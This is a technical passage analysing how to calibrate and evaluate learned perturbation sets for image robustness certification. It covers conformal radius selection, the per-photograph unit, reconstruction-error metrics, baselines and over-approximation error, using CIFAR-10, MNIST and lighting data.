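- Every R̂ᵢ is at least Rᵢ, because the search found an actual code at that distance that reproduces x̃ᵢ within δ. If the search finds nothing, R̂ᵢ is infinite.
- The k-th smallest R̂ is therefore at least the k-th smallest R. If k of the pairs have R̂ᵢ ≤ t, the same k pairs also have Rᵢ ≤ t.
- By the conformal argument, a ball whose radius is the k-th smallest R covers a new pair with probability at least 1 − α. The ball found by the search contains that ball, so it covers the new pair whenever the smaller one does.

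The proof assumes nothing about how the search works, so a poor search can make the radius larger but does not invalidate the result. The search can be crude, or it can put more effort into some pairs than others. If a few difficult pairs keep the radius large, it is legitimate to search again on those pairs alone.

The search can start from the encoder's mean. One pass through the decoder shows whether the mean meets the tolerance. If so, its norm is already a valid R̂. Otherwise, using that norm would invalidate the proof.

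With 1,000 pairs and α = 0.05, the radius stays finite if the search finds no code for up to 49 of them. If it finds none for 50, the 951st smallest score is infinite and so is the radius. Either the generator can't reproduce enough of the variations at this tolerance, or the search is missing codes that would work. The encoder norm would have given a finite radius for the same pairs, with no indication of either problem.

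### Photographs and scenes as the unit

The calculations with n = 1,000 assume one score per photograph, but CIFAR-10 has 12,000 validation pairs, made from 1,000 photographs with 12 corruptions each. These pairs are not exchangeable with a pair from a new photograph, because each shares its photograph with 11 others, while the new pair shares its photograph with none of them. If a photograph is unusual, all 12 of its norms may be unusual too.

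The photographs themselves are exchangeable if new photographs come from the same source, because Wong and Kolter set them aside at random. If we draw one corruption at random for each validation photograph, we get 1,000 scores, and the earlier calculation applies to them unchanged. Alkhatib and Tay similarly use one altered copy of each original image, and they assume exchangeability only for the originals.

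We can also keep all 12,000 scores. Adding the new photograph's 12 scores would make 12,012. By exchangeability, the new photograph's scores are on average no more likely than any other photograph's to exceed a threshold computed from all 12,012. The smallest threshold that includes 95% of them is the 11,412th smallest score, because 12,012 × 0.95 = 11,411.4. We don't know the new scores, but leaving them out cannot lower the 11,412th smallest score, so it is safe to use the 11,412th smallest of the 12,000 validation scores.

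Treating the pairs as independent would give rank 11,401, which is nearly the same, so the clustering hardly affects the radius. It has a larger effect on how much the realized share can differ from the target. With 12,000 independent pairs, the share's standard deviation would be 0.20 percentage points. If the 12 pairs from each photograph were always all inside or all outside, it would be 0.69 percentage points, the same as for 1,000 independent pairs.

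Clustering matters much more for the maximum rule. If each photograph's score is the highest of its 12 norms, the largest of the 12,000 norms is also the largest of the 1,000 photograph scores. A new photograph then has a pair outside the ball with probability at most 1/1,001. Treating the pairs as independent would give 1/12,001 for a new pair, which is up to twelve times too low. At the 1/1,001 limit, about ten of the 10,000 test photographs would have a pair outside the ball, and the generator that starts from clean photographs has none.

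The lighting data have far fewer units for calibration, only 25 validation scenes. The maximum rule has an expected miss rate of up to 1/26, or 3.8%, and no radius calibrated on these scenes can guarantee a lower one. If the scenes are independent, the share of new scenes that the radius fully includes follows a Beta(25, 1) distribution, so one set of 25 scenes in twenty would give a radius that leaves more than 11% of new scenes with at least one pair outside. The maximum rule would need 59 validation scenes to give 95% confidence of fully including 95% of new scenes.

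Even these figures rest on the doubtful assumption that the validation scenes are exchangeable with new ones. Wong and Kolter describe the 25 as "drylab" scenes, which suggests that they come from one laboratory. If they share a room, their lighting changes may differ from those in a kitchen. In the worst case, the 25 scenes are closer to one independent unit than to 25. It would be better to hold out a random selection of rooms and treat each room as the unit. Similarly, when a sentence has several rewordings, the sentence is the unit, although it is harder to say which population the rewordings come from.

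### Kinds of variation hidden by the average

An average miss rate doesn't show which pairs the ball leaves out. A 5% miss rate means losing about one in twenty photographs of each corruption only if the misses are spread evenly, and on CIFAR-10 they aren't. Wong and Kolter report that the ball of radius 5 that excludes fog also excludes frost, snow, elastic distortion and glass blur, while all the motion blur and JPEG compression stays inside with the defocus blur. Each corruption makes up one twelfth of the pairs, so the ball contains at most 7/12 of them, or 58%. That figure alone could be mistaken for coverage of just over half of each corruption.

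Higher average coverage can hide the same problem. At a radius of 10.2, three quarters of the pairs are inside the ball. If the rest all belong to the five distant corruptions, 60% of the pairs for those corruptions are outside. At a miss rate of 5%, about 600 of the 12,000 validation pairs can be outside, and if those are all foggy, the ball leaves out about 60% of the 1,000 foggy photographs.

Wong and Kolter certified a material-recognition model at a radius of 7.35, the median encoder norm, and described this as certifying robustness to 50% of lighting perturbations. But the pairs with norms below 7.35 may be mainly those with similar flash directions. In that case, the certificate would cover few changes in which the flash moves from one side of a room to the other.

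Feldman and colleagues checked for uneven coverage by splitting their test data into three clusters of similar inputs and comparing the coverage in each cluster with the 90% target. The CVAE regions came closer to the target than those of the competing methods, but they did not match it exactly in every cluster. The conformal guarantee applies only to average coverage over all inputs, so it allows these differences.

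The remedy is to calibrate a separate radius for each kind of corruption. For CIFAR-10, this means sorting the scores of the 1,000 foggy validation pairs, taking the 951st smallest as the radius, and doing the same for the other eleven corruptions. Each radius covers a new pair of its own kind with probability at least 95%. All twelve balls have the same centre, so the largest contains the others and covers every kind with at least that probability, though its radius is larger than necessary for the nearer kinds.

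When every photograph comes with all twelve corruptions, a single calculation can also cover every kind. It takes each photograph's highest score across the twelve corruptions and sets the radius to the 951st smallest of the 1,000 results. All twelve corruptions of a new photograph then fall inside the set with probability at least 95%, so each corruption falls inside at least that often. This radius is never smaller than the one from separate calibration, because it has to cover all twelve corruptions of the same photograph at once.

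Calibrating groups separately reduces precision when it leaves fewer independent photographs in each group. Grouping by corruption divides the pairs within each photograph, so every kind still has 1,000 independent photographs and no precision is lost. Grouping by class divides the photographs, so with ten classes, a guarantee for frogs alone uses only about 100. The rank is then 96, and the standard deviation of the realized share rises from 0.69 to about 2.1 percentage points. A miss rate of 5% needs at least 19 independent units per group, and 1% needs at least 99. With the minimum of 19, the threshold is the largest score in the group, and one time in twenty it includes fewer than 85.4% of the group's new members.

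Separate calibration also makes the most distant kind determine the size of the whole ball. If covering fog requires a radius of 25, the ball extends to 25 in every direction, including directions that have nothing to do with fog. Changing the ball's shape might avoid some of this. Alkhatib and Tay learn a separate scale and exponent for each dimension of their embedding space, so that the set contains the altered copies but excludes as many unrelated images as possible. They learn the shape on one set of data and then calibrate the threshold on another, which preserves the conformal guarantee. Their sets excluded substantially more unrelated images than ordinary conformal balls at the same target coverage. The same procedure could extend a latent ball towards fog without enlarging it in every direction, although their experiments involve embeddings and not a decoder.

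## Reconstruction error inside the ball

After choosing a radius, we need to know the approximation error for each held-out x̃, which is the smallest distance between x̃ and any output of the latent ball. Nobody can compute this minimum exactly for a neural network, so Wong and Kolter report several errors that are easier to compute, two of which are meant as estimates of the minimum.

### Four errors for one pair

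Each error is a squared difference between x̃ and a decoded image, averaged over the m pixel values:

e(u) = (1/m) ‖x̃ − g(u·σ(x) + μ(x), x)‖²

The four errors differ only in the choice of u.

The encoder approximation error starts from the vector u₀ = (μ(x, x̃) − μ(x)) / σ(x), whose length is the encoder norm. If u₀ is longer than ε, we project it onto the surface of the ball by multiplying it by ε/‖u₀‖. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the foggy photograph has u₀ = (3, −0.5), with length 3.04. This vector is unchanged if the ball has radius 4, but a radius of 2 shrinks it to (1.97, −0.33), so the decoder receives the code (1.99, −0.66) instead of (2.5, −1). When the radius equals the largest encoder norm among the validation pairs, projection rarely changes u₀. For the CIFAR-10 generator that starts from clean photographs, no test pair requires projection, so the encoder error is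 the error at the encoder's mean.

The search-based error starts from that projected vector and improves it by projected gradient descent:

1. Decode u and compute the gradient of e(u), the direction in which the error rises fastest.
2. Move u in the opposite direction with step size ε/20.
3. If u has left the ball, project it back to the surface.
4. Repeat, for 50 steps in all.

The expected error is the average of e(u) over codes drawn from the prior truncated at radius ε. Wong and Kolter use five draws per pair, which is few for a single pair but enough for an average over a test set.

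The ordinary reconstruction error of a CVAE uses one random draw from the encoder's distribution. Nothing confines this draw to the ball.

(In the paper's formulas, only the reconstruction error has the factor 1/m, but the tables give averages over pixel values throughout. The squared error in the theorem is a sum. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, an average of 0.005 is a sum of about 15.)

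### Which errors bound the minimum

Any code in the ball gives an upper bound on the approximation error, because the minimum can't exceed the error of a particular code. The encoder error and the search error are therefore both upper bounds. So is the expected error, since an average can't be below the minimum. If the search keeps the best code it has visited, including its starting point, then for every pair

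approximation error ≤ search error ≤ encoder error

The reconstruction error is an upper bound only if the draw lands in the ball, and we can use the KL divergence to estimate whether it does. The mean squared distance between a draw and the prior mean is 2·KL + k + Σ ln ρᵢ, where k is the number of latent dimensions and ρᵢ is the encoder's variance divided by the prior's. If the encoder's variances are on the whole no larger than the prior's, the last term is zero or negative, and a typical draw is at most √(2·KL + k) from the prior mean. For a pair with average KL divergence, this limit is about 25 on CIFAR-10 and 13 on the rotated digits. The balls have radii of 28 and 14, so most draws should fall inside. On the lighting data, the limit is about 20 and the radius is 17, so this estimate doesn't show whether most draws fall inside.

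A search that finds a code with an error below the tolerance δ proves that the ball covers the pair, but one that ends above δ doesn't prove the pair is uncovered, because it may have missed a better code. The error is not a convex function of u, so gradient descent can end in a local minimum. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019), a study of image generators, found that searches over the latent codes of a whole generator quickly get stuck in local minima. The share of tested pairs that any such search shows to be covered is therefore a lower bound on the share that the ball covers.

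### The published errors

These are Wong and Kolter's test-set averages. For the digits, they averaged over five passes through the test set with fresh random perturbations.

| Setting | Radius | Encoder error | Search error | Expected error | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, noise, fully connected network | 28 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Digits, noise, convolutional network | 29 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
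| Digits, rotated, scaled and moved | 14 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| The same, one fixed variation per digit | 14 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| The same, five fixed variations per digit | 14 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10, clean to corrupted | 28 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.029 | 0.00057 |
| CIFAR-10, any two versions | 34 | 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.035 | 0.00083 |
| CIFAR-10, two corrupted versions | 28 | 0.019 | 0.007 | 0.038 | 0.00085 |
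| Lighting, 125 × 187 pixels | 17 | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.049 | 0.0040 |
| Lighting, 250 × 375 pixels | 25 | 0.034 | 0.008 | 0.049 | 0.0042 |
| Lighting, 500 × 750 pixels | 21 | 0.060 | 0.009 | 0.048 | 0.0055 |

For the rotated digits and the lighting changes, the search cuts the encoder error to between 15% and 38% of its starting value. On the clean-to-corrupted CIFAR-10 pairs, the error rises from 0.005 to 0.006. These figures are rounded, so the real increase may be tiny, but the average error could not have risen at all if the search had kept its best code.

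The step size may explain this. In the usual version of projected gradient descent for a Euclidean ball, every step has the same length however small the gradient is. If the table's results come from that version, each step on CIFAR-10 has length 1.4, while half the encoder norms are below 3.9. Such a search can repeatedly overshoot a good code, and it ends wherever the fiftieth step lands. The demonstration code in locuslab's post also returns the last code instead of the best one, although it uses Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes. Keeping the best code takes almost no extra computation and would remove the anomaly.

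The reconstruction errors suggest that the search also stops far above the minimum. On CIFAR-10, the average error of a random draw from the encoder's distribution is about a tenth of the search error. For the rotated digits, the average is 0.04, compared with 0.11 for the search. Most of these draws should be inside the ball, as calculated above, so their errors are better upper bounds on the minimum than the errors after 50 gradient steps. In locuslab's frog demonstration, which starts its search from random codes, the average error was still falling when the search stopped, from 0.0018 after forty steps to 0.0017 at the end. A better search would start from the encoder's mean and several draws around it, project each onto the ball, run until the error stops improving and keep the best code overall.

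The anomaly isn't visible in the condensed table in the paper's main text. The approximation error column contains the search error for the rotated digits and the lighting, but the encoder error for CIFAR-10, and the entries aren't labeled to show this. Each entry is the smaller of the two errors, which is a legitimate upper bound.

In the full lighting table, the headings for expected error and over-approximation error (the largest error in the ball) are almost certainly swapped. The table lists values near 0.049 as over-approximation error and 0.13, 0.27 and 0.33 as expected error, but expected error is an average and can't exceed the maximum. The condensed table also lists 0.049 as the expected error. The table above corrects the headings.

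### Higher resolutions and fewer examples

The encoder error triples between the smallest and largest lighting images, from 0.019 to 0.060, while the search error rises by half, from 0.006 to 0.009. Wong and Kolter describe the quality metrics as slightly worse at higher resolution, which is fair for the search error but not for the encoder error. The largest images have sixteen times as many pixels as the smallest, but the latent space stays at 256 dimensions, and the generators for the two higher resolutions received only 100 and 25 passes of further training after the original 1,000. The ball still contains fairly good codes for the larger images, but the encoder's mean is a much worse estimate of them.

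Wong and Kolter conclude from their experiments on rotated digits that a modest amount of perturbed data is enough to train the generator. In the main experiment, every pass through the training data used new random rotations, scalings and placements. They then trained a second generator on only one fixed variation of each digit. Its search error was 0.10, compared with 0.11 for the first generator. Its expected error was somewhat higher, at 0.61 compared with 0.54, but training on five fixed variations per digit removed that difference.

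One variation per digit still gives 59,000 pairs, which together include rotations and placements of every kind. The generator could learn from one digit how to rotate another. Its decoder also contains five spatial transformers, components built to rotate, scale and move an image, so it had much less to learn than a network that must learn from scratch how to add fog. The result supports collecting one variation from each of many inputs rather than many variations of a few inputs. It doesn't show that a few hundred pairs would be enough, or that one variation per photograph would be enough for corruptions.

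### Which image to start from

Wong and Kolter paired the images differently for each of the three CIFAR-10 generators in the table. They find that all the metrics are substantially lower when x is the clean photograph, and they recommend this pairing whenever a clean version is known.

The encoder errors strongly favor clean originals, at 0.005 compared with 0.019 for the other two arrangements. The search errors are much closer together. With two corrupted versions, the search reaches 0.007, nearly as low as the 0.006 for clean originals, although the 0.006 might be lower with a search that kept its best codes. Judging by the search, most of the apparent disadvantage of using two corrupted versions comes from the encoder's mean, and the ball contains outputs almost as close to x̃ as those for clean originals. Ranking the generators by encoder error alone would make one seem nearly four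 times as good as another.

The generators in the three rows also perform different tasks. One that turns a foggy frog into a blurred frog has to remove the fog, reconstruct what it hid and add the blur. The average KL divergence, which reflects how much information the encoder has to supply, rises from 69 for clean originals to 161 for any two versions and 183 for two corrupted versions. The distance between x and x̃ also differs, so two generators with the same error may not have done equally well. A fair comparison needs to measure each generator's errors against the errors from leaving x unchanged.

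### The do-nothing baseline

Leaving x unchanged gives a baseline error of d(x, x̃) without a generator. If the search error for a pair is not clearly below this baseline, the generator has added nothing, even if the error is small. For example, if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and x̃ is the same photograph made brighter by 0.07 at every pixel, the baseline is 0.0049, which matches the CIFAR-10 generator's average encoder error.

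The ratio of the search error to d(x, x̃) is a useful way to report the comparison. A ratio of 0.1 means that the search error is 90% smaller than the squared difference between the original and its variation. A ratio near 1 means that the decoder did about as well as copying its input would. None of the published tables includes d(x, x̃), so we can't compute the ratio for the corruptions or the lighting.

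For noise on the digits, the baseline is the mean square of the noise. Noise drawn uniformly between −0.3 and 0.3 has a mean square of 0.3²/3 = 0.03, and clipping the noisy pixels to the range from 0 to 1 makes it somewhat smaller. The published encoder and search errors are between 0.25 and 0.31, eight to ten times as large. Taken at face value, they mean that the clean digit approximates the noisy digit far better than anything found in the learned set.

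A difference in pixel scaling is a more likely explanation. Programs that use MNIST commonly subtract the average pixel value and divide by the standard deviation, which is about 0.31. If Wong and Kolter's program did this after adding the noise, the baseline would be 0.03/0.31², or about 0.32, which matches the expected error in the table. The errors for rotated digits also suggest a difference in scaling. On a scale from 0 to 1, two digits that don't overlap in a 42 × 42 image have a mean squared error of only about 0.1, but the average error for random codes is 0.54.

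If this guess is right, the generator still reproduces noise poorly. The encoder's mean reduces the error by at most 5% relative to the clean digit, and the search reduces it by about a fifth. That would not be surprising, since the noise is independent across pixels and a code has to describe hundreds of unrelated numbers. But this is only a guess, and anyone using the digit errors should first check the scaling in the released code. The same applies to CIFAR-10 and the lighting data, because the size of a 0.005 tolerance depends on whether the values are on a scale from 0 to 1 or have been divided by a standard deviation.

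The tables do include the expected error, but it is a poor substitute for the baseline because a low expected error isn't good in itself. Comparing it with the encoder error does show whether choosing the code with knowledge of x̃ helps. It clearly helps on CIFAR-10, where the encoder error is about a sixth of the expected error, but not on the noisy digits, where the encoder error is hardly lower. To see why a low expected error can mislead, suppose that the generator's outputs for x have exactly the same distribution as the real variations, with variance V per pixel value. The mean squared difference between a random output and a random real variation is then 2V. A generator that ignored its code and always returned the average of all the real variations would score V, half as much, even though it would cover almost nothing.

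Wong and Kolter's second theorem bounds the expected error by the first theorem's squared-error bound multiplied by a constant that grows exponentially with the bounds on the KL divergence. They consider some gap between the two error bounds desirable, because forcing the average output close to one particular x̃ would leave the set with little variety.

### From a mean error to a coverage rate

All the published errors are averages over pairs, while coverage is the share of pairs with an error within δ. Markov's inequality connects the two. If errors are never negative and average M, the share of pairs with an error of δ or more is at most M/δ. This is because a share s of pairs with errors of at least δ contributes at least s·δ to the average, and the other pairs can't contribute less than zero.

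With an average of 0.005, the inequality gives:

| Tolerance δ | Largest possible share of pairs at or above δ |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 5% |

The average error therefore guarantees nothing about coverage at a tolerance equal to that average, but it doesn't rule out good coverage either. If every pair had an error of exactly 0.005, the set would cover all of them at δ = 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, coverage could be as high as 99.7% even at δ = 0.002, because a few pairs with errors near 1 could account for most of the average.

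An average error, like an average miss rate, can be low even when the generator fails on every example of one kind of variation. Suppose the generator reproduces eleven of the twelve CIFAR-10 corruptions perfectly and has an error of 0.06 on every foggy photograph. The overall average is 0.06/12 = 0.005, the same as the published encoder error. At δ = 0.05, coverage is 92% overall and zero for fog.

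Since the search has to compute the error of every pair before anyone can average them, reporting coverage takes hardly any extra work:

1. Choose ε and δ using the validation pairs, and compare δ with d(x, x̃) on those pairs.
2. For each test pair, record the lowest error among all the codes tried inside the ball.
3. Count the pairs with errors within δ, separately for each kind of variation.
4. Compute a confidence interval from the number of independent photographs or scenes.

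The last step is to compute a 95% upper limit on the miss rate from k misses in n independent units. This limit is the rate at which k or fewer misses would occur only 5% of the time under the binomial distribution. With no misses, it is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For the 30 lighting test scenes, p is 9.5%, so even if the test found no misses, about one new scene in ten could contain a miss. With misses in two scenes, the limit would be almost 20%. Treating the 18,000 test pairs as independent would give a limit of 0.02% with no misses.

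Counting a scene as a miss when any of its 600 pairs fails is strict. The alternative is to compute coverage within each scene, average the results, and get an interval by repeatedly resampling whole scenes. But if no pair fails, every resample has perfect coverage and the interval has zero width, so the binomial calculation is still needed.

CIFAR-10 allows much finer statements. Each corruption has 10,000 test photographs, and 50 misses among the foggy ones would give a miss rate of 0.5% with an upper limit of about 0.63%. (This interval reflects only the choice of test photographs. If the search overlooked good codes, the true miss rate could be lower still.)

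A plot of coverage against δ for each corruption, with the do-nothing baseline as a second curve, would show all of this and let readers choose their own tolerance.

### Squared error and visible difference

A coverage rate depends on the distance d as much as on δ. Wong and Kolter's definition allows any distance, but their theorems and tables use squared error, which is easy to compute and follows from the CVAE's training objective. However, squared error often doesn't match the differences people see.

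Shifting an image of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes sideways by one pixel leaves it looking the same but changes every pixel from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, so the mean squared error is 1. A plain grey image has an error of only 0.25, so by squared error it is the better copy. Elastic distortion and glass blur both move pixels locally, so a generator could produce a convincing distortion of the right kind and still fail the test because the details are in the wrong place.

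The opposite mistake is to accept a reconstruction with an obvious defect. In a 32 × 32 photograph, a 4 × 4 patch that is wrong by half the pixel range adds only 0.0039 to the mean squared error, so the image can pass at δ = 0.005 even if the patch contains the frog's eye. A milder version of this mistake can occur with fog. A generator that lowers the contrast and lightens the whole photograph removes most of the squared error without reproducing any of the fog's texture.

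A perceptual distance runs both images through a trained network and compares their features instead of their pixels. It is less sensitive to small shifts, but it depends on which features the network learned. A network trained to recognise objects in all weathers may give a clean photograph and its foggy version nearly the same features. The do-nothing baseline is then tiny, and a generator that adds no fog passes easily. Minimising the distance over hundreds of latent dimensions can also find images whose features are close to the target's even though the images themselves are not. One precaution is to search with one distance and check the resulting images with another, computing the do-nothing baseline for both.

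### Recovery tests on held-out images

Researchers searched generators for codes that reproduce held-out images before learned perturbation sets existed. They mostly used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator is trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. A GAN usually has no encoder, so finding the code for a given image requires a search or a separately trained network. *GAN Inversion* (2021), a survey of such methods, describes a two-step approach in which a network makes a first estimate and an optimiser refines it. Wong and Kolter's search works the same way, except that their encoder comes from the original training and their codes must stay within the ball.

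*Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery* (2019) used recovery errors to test whether generators had memorised their training data. It searched for the latent code that best reproduced each face photograph, then compared the distribution of errors on training faces with that on validation faces. For two GANs trained on 26,000 faces, the two distributions were almost the same, and the small gap was statistically consistent with no overfitting. Generators trained directly to reproduce their training images, however, recovered training faces better than validation faces when the training set had fewer than 8,192 images.

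A CVAE is also trained on reconstruction, so it is important to compare training and held-out errors. This matters most for the lighting generator, which had fewer than 1,000 training scenes, although each supplied hundreds of pairs. Wong and Kolter note that all their metrics can be computed on both training and test data to measure generalisation, but they give only test values in their tables. A test error of 0.006 would suggest good generalisation if the training error were 0.005, but overfitting if it were 0.0005.

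The face experiment also ran the search on images that the generators had produced, and the recovery errors were quite low. A coverage test can use the same control by drawing codes inside the ball, decoding them and running the search on the resulting images without the original codes. The set covers all of these images by construction, so any failure comes from the search. If the search fails on 8% of them, a similar failure rate on real variations is weak evidence of gaps in the set. The codes should have lengths similar to those of the real pairs, because codes drawn from the prior lie much farther out than most encoded corruptions. Even if the search succeeds on every generated image, it may work less well on real ones.

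*Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* looked for things that a generator can't produce. Searching over the code of the whole generator was unreliable, so it searched over the input to the later layers instead. Everything the full generator can output is also an output of those layers for some input, so if no input to them can reproduce an object, no code can either. The same idea could strengthen a negative result for a learned perturbation set. We would hold fixed whatever the decoder receives directly from x and search freely over the features inside the decoder for values that reproduce the foggy frog. If this easier search also fails, a gap in the set becomes a more plausible explanation than a bad search. If it succeeds, we learn little, because the later layers can usually produce many images that no code in the ball leads to.

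Even the easier search does not guarantee the best reconstruction. *GAN Inversion* describes a method by Lei and colleagues that recovers the input of certain networks layer by layer with linear programs, which a computer can solve exactly. Among other conditions, the layers must grow by a constant factor and the final activation must be ReLU or leaky ReLU, which are functions made of two straight pieces. Wong and Kolter's decoder for rotated digits ends in a plain convolution after its spatial transformers, so it does not meet these conditions.

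Later users of learned perturbation sets have mostly gone back to inspecting sample images. Wu and colleagues support their claim that the sets capture real-world shifts with images made by stepping through the latent space on a grid. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* repeats the claim and also points to a figure. Such samples can show that the generator makes plausible fog, but not that the set contains the fog in a particular held-out photograph. Wu and colleagues add that when a proof fails, the verifier returns a counterexample, which a person can inspect to judge whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. This catches bad images in the set, but a real variation missing from the set can never be a counterexample, so finding it requires a held-out pair and a search of the set.

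## Balls that are too large and kinds of variation never seen

A set that contains every possible image covers every held-out pair, and a ball of ordinary size can produce such a set. Suppose a generator ignores the photograph and outputs its latent code as an image, with one latent dimension for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph. Its prior mean is mid-grey, 0.5 in every dimension on a scale from 0 to 1, and its prior standard deviation is 1. Every value in an image is within 0.5 of mid-grey, so every image is within 0.5 × √3,072 ≈ 27.7 of the prior mean. A ball of radius 28, the radius Wong and Kolter chose for their corruptions, therefore contains every possible CIFAR-10 image. It covers the foggy frog at a tolerance of zero, but it would also cover a truck labelled as a variation of the frog.

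### The largest error in the ball

The over-approximation error measures how far the ball strays. It is the largest distance between x̃ and any output of the latent ball:

max e(u) over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ ε

Here e(u) is the mean squared error between x̃ and the image decoded from u, as before. Wong and Kolter run their gradient search in reverse, towards larger errors, from a random starting code. Any code in the ball gives a lower bound on the maximum, so the true values may be higher than these test-set averages:

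| Setting | Over-approximation error | Ratio to expected error |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, noise, fully connected network | 0.65 | 2.0 |
| Digits, noise, convolutional network | 0.35 | 1.1 |
| Digits, rotated, scaled and moved | 1.03 | 1.9 |
| The same, one fixed variation per digit | 1.34 | 2.2 |
| The same, five fixed variations per digit | 0.86 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10, clean to corrupted | 0.17 | 5.9 |
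| CIFAR-10, any two versions | 0.20 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-10, two corrupted versions | 0.17 | 4.5 |
| Lighting, 125 × 187 pixels | 0.13 | 2.7 |
| Lighting, 250 × 375 pixels | 0.27 | 5.5 |
| Lighting, 500 × 750 pixels | 0.33 | 6.9 |

(The ratios are calculations from the published averages, and the lighting rows correct the swapped headings.)

These numbers show differences that the approximation error does not. From the smallest to the largest lighting images, the search error rises by only half, while the over-approximation error rises from 0.13 to 0.33. The ball for the largest images therefore contains outputs much farther from the real photographs.

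Training a CVAE does not control this error. Wong and Kolter show why with a function that is zero everywhere except for a narrow spike:

s(z) = a − a³|z| if |z| < 1/a², and 0 otherwise

The spike is a triangle of height a and width 2/a², so its area is 1/a. The standard normal density never exceeds 0.4, so the average of s(z) over random draws is at most 0.4/a. As a grows, the average error approaches zero while the largest error, which equals a, grows without limit. For example, raising a from 10 to 100 lowers the bound on the average from 0.04 to 0.004.

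The search would also miss a spike like this, because fewer than 1% of random starting codes land on it when a = 10 and the gradient is zero everywhere else. A trained decoder probably has no spikes that steep. But even without them, it could behave badly everywhere within 10 of the prior mean without changing the average over the prior, because in 500 dimensions practically no random draw lands in that region.

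### Distant variations that are valid

Wong and Kolter report the over-approximation error but see no need to minimise it. They give the example of rotated digits, where even a perfect set would have a high over-approximation error.

A small calculation supports them. Suppose a "1" is a stroke 3 pixels wide and 20 long, and let x̃ be this stroke turned 45 degrees to the left. The same stroke turned 45 degrees to the right is an equally valid variation. The two strokes share 9 pixels where they cross, so they differ in 102 pixels, which is a mean squared error of 0.058 in a 42 × 42 image. Closing the loops of a "3" with 20 extra pixels turns it into an "8", but the error is only 0.011, about a fifth of the error for the valid rotation.

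The published values for digits could therefore come entirely from valid images. If the program divided pixel values by their standard deviation, as the earlier comparison with the noise suggested, two normal-sized digits with no strokes in common would have an error of about 1.05, and enlarging one of them by the permitted factor of 1.3 would raise that to about 1.4. The generator trained on one variation per digit looks worse than the main one, with an error of 1.34 rather than 1.03, but neither value proves that the ball contains invalid images.

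A low value can even be a bad sign. For noise of up to 0.3 per pixel, we know the true set and can calculate the errors for a perfect copy of it. If the noise in x̃ is uniform, and we ignore clipping, a random member of the true set has an average squared error of 0.06 and the farthest member has 0.21, a ratio of 3.5 whatever the pixel scaling. The two learned sets have ratios of 2.0 and 1.1. The lower ratio is for the convolutional network, and it means that the farthest output found is hardly farther from x̃ than an average one. This set is probably too small, which fits Wong and Kolter's suggestion that the convolutional network limits the size of its set.

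Over-approximation error is best judged against the spread of the real variations. A ball that covers all twelve corruptions of a frog must contain something close to each, so its over-approximation error for the foggy frog can't be much lower than the distance from the foggy frog to the most different of the other eleven. Computing that distance doesn't require a generator. An over-approximation error several times larger than that distance would be a reason to look at the images that produce it.

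We could also measure the distance from each output to the nearest valid variation of x instead of to one particular x̃. For the digits, we would fit the best rotation, scale and placement to the output and record the remaining error. For the lighting data, we would compare the output with all 25 photographs of the scene. Wong and Kolter found that at the full radius of 17, attacks on a material-recognition model began to add dark shadows that obscured objects. Comparing these images with the 25 photographs would help show whether any flash direction in that room produces such shadows.

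A more direct test uses decoys, which are targets that are certainly not variations of x, such as a different photograph or the frog with its head painted over. We run the search on each decoy and count how many the ball reproduces within δ. The universal generator reproduces every decoy. The CIFAR-10 decoder could plausibly reproduce some, because it turns the 500-dimensional code into an extra 32 × 32 channel and stacks this on top of the photograph, so the code could encode a rough picture of its own. In the decoder for rotated digits, the code only controls how five spatial transformers move and warp the input. This makes the decoder much less able to produce another digit, but it also means that the decoder couldn't add fog at any radius.

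### Precision and recall for one input

Researchers who evaluate ordinary image generators measure both kinds of failure together. Sajjadi and colleagues (2018) adapted the terms precision and recall for this purpose. Roughly, precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of real images, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones. A generator that returns the same realistic image of a frog in fog for every code has high precision and low recall.

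Kynkäänniemi and colleagues (2019) made "range" concrete. They convert every image to a list of features with a trained network, then draw a ball around each real image that reaches its k-th nearest real neighbour, and do the same for the generated images. Precision is the fraction of generated images that lie in at least one real image's ball, and recall is the fraction of real images that lie in at least one generated image's ball.

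Suppose k = 1 and the features are single numbers. The real images are at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the generated ones are at 0.5, 1.5 and 12.

- Each real ball has radius 1. The generated images at 0.5 and 1.5 lie inside one, and the image at 12 does not, so precision is 2/3.
- The generated balls have radii 1, 1 and 10.5. The first two contain the real images at 0, 1 and 2. The third stretches from 1.5 to 22.5 and so contains the real image at 3, which makes recall 4/4.

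The recall is too high because a stray output at 12 counts as covering a real image at 3. Naeem and colleagues (2020) avoid this by drawing balls only around real images and counting how many contain a generated image. The ball around 3 runs from 2 to 4 and contains no generated image, so the score falls to 3/4. They call this score coverage, but it depends on where random outputs fall, whereas a latent ball covers x̃ if a search can find any suitable code.

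These methods need changes when the perturbation set belongs to a single input. If variations of different photographs were pooled, a generator could score well by ignoring x and returning random foggy photographs from its training data, even though none of them would be a variation of x. The comparison therefore has to stay within one photograph or scene, which leaves only twelve real corruptions of a photograph or 25 lightings of a scene. The nearest neighbour of a foggy frog is then probably the same frog with a different corruption, and a ball large enough to reach it doesn't measure how much one instance of fog can differ from another.

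A fixed tolerance avoids the problem. Recall for one input is then the share of its real variations that the ball reproduces within δ, which is coverage. Precision is the share of outputs within δ of some real variation of the same input. But precision measured this way is too low whenever the set of real variations is incomplete. For example, a generator may add realistic fog that counts as an error because its texture differs from the one example in the dataset. For the corruptions, we can run the corruption program again to get more examples, but matching a random texture in detail would take far too many. Human judges are probably better for those cases.

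Precision also depends on how we choose the outputs. Nearly all random draws from the prior are farther out than most encoded corruptions, so it makes sense to draw codes at several lengths and report precision for each. If precision drops sharply beyond some length, extending the radius past that length adds mostly bad images.

### Corruptions absent from training

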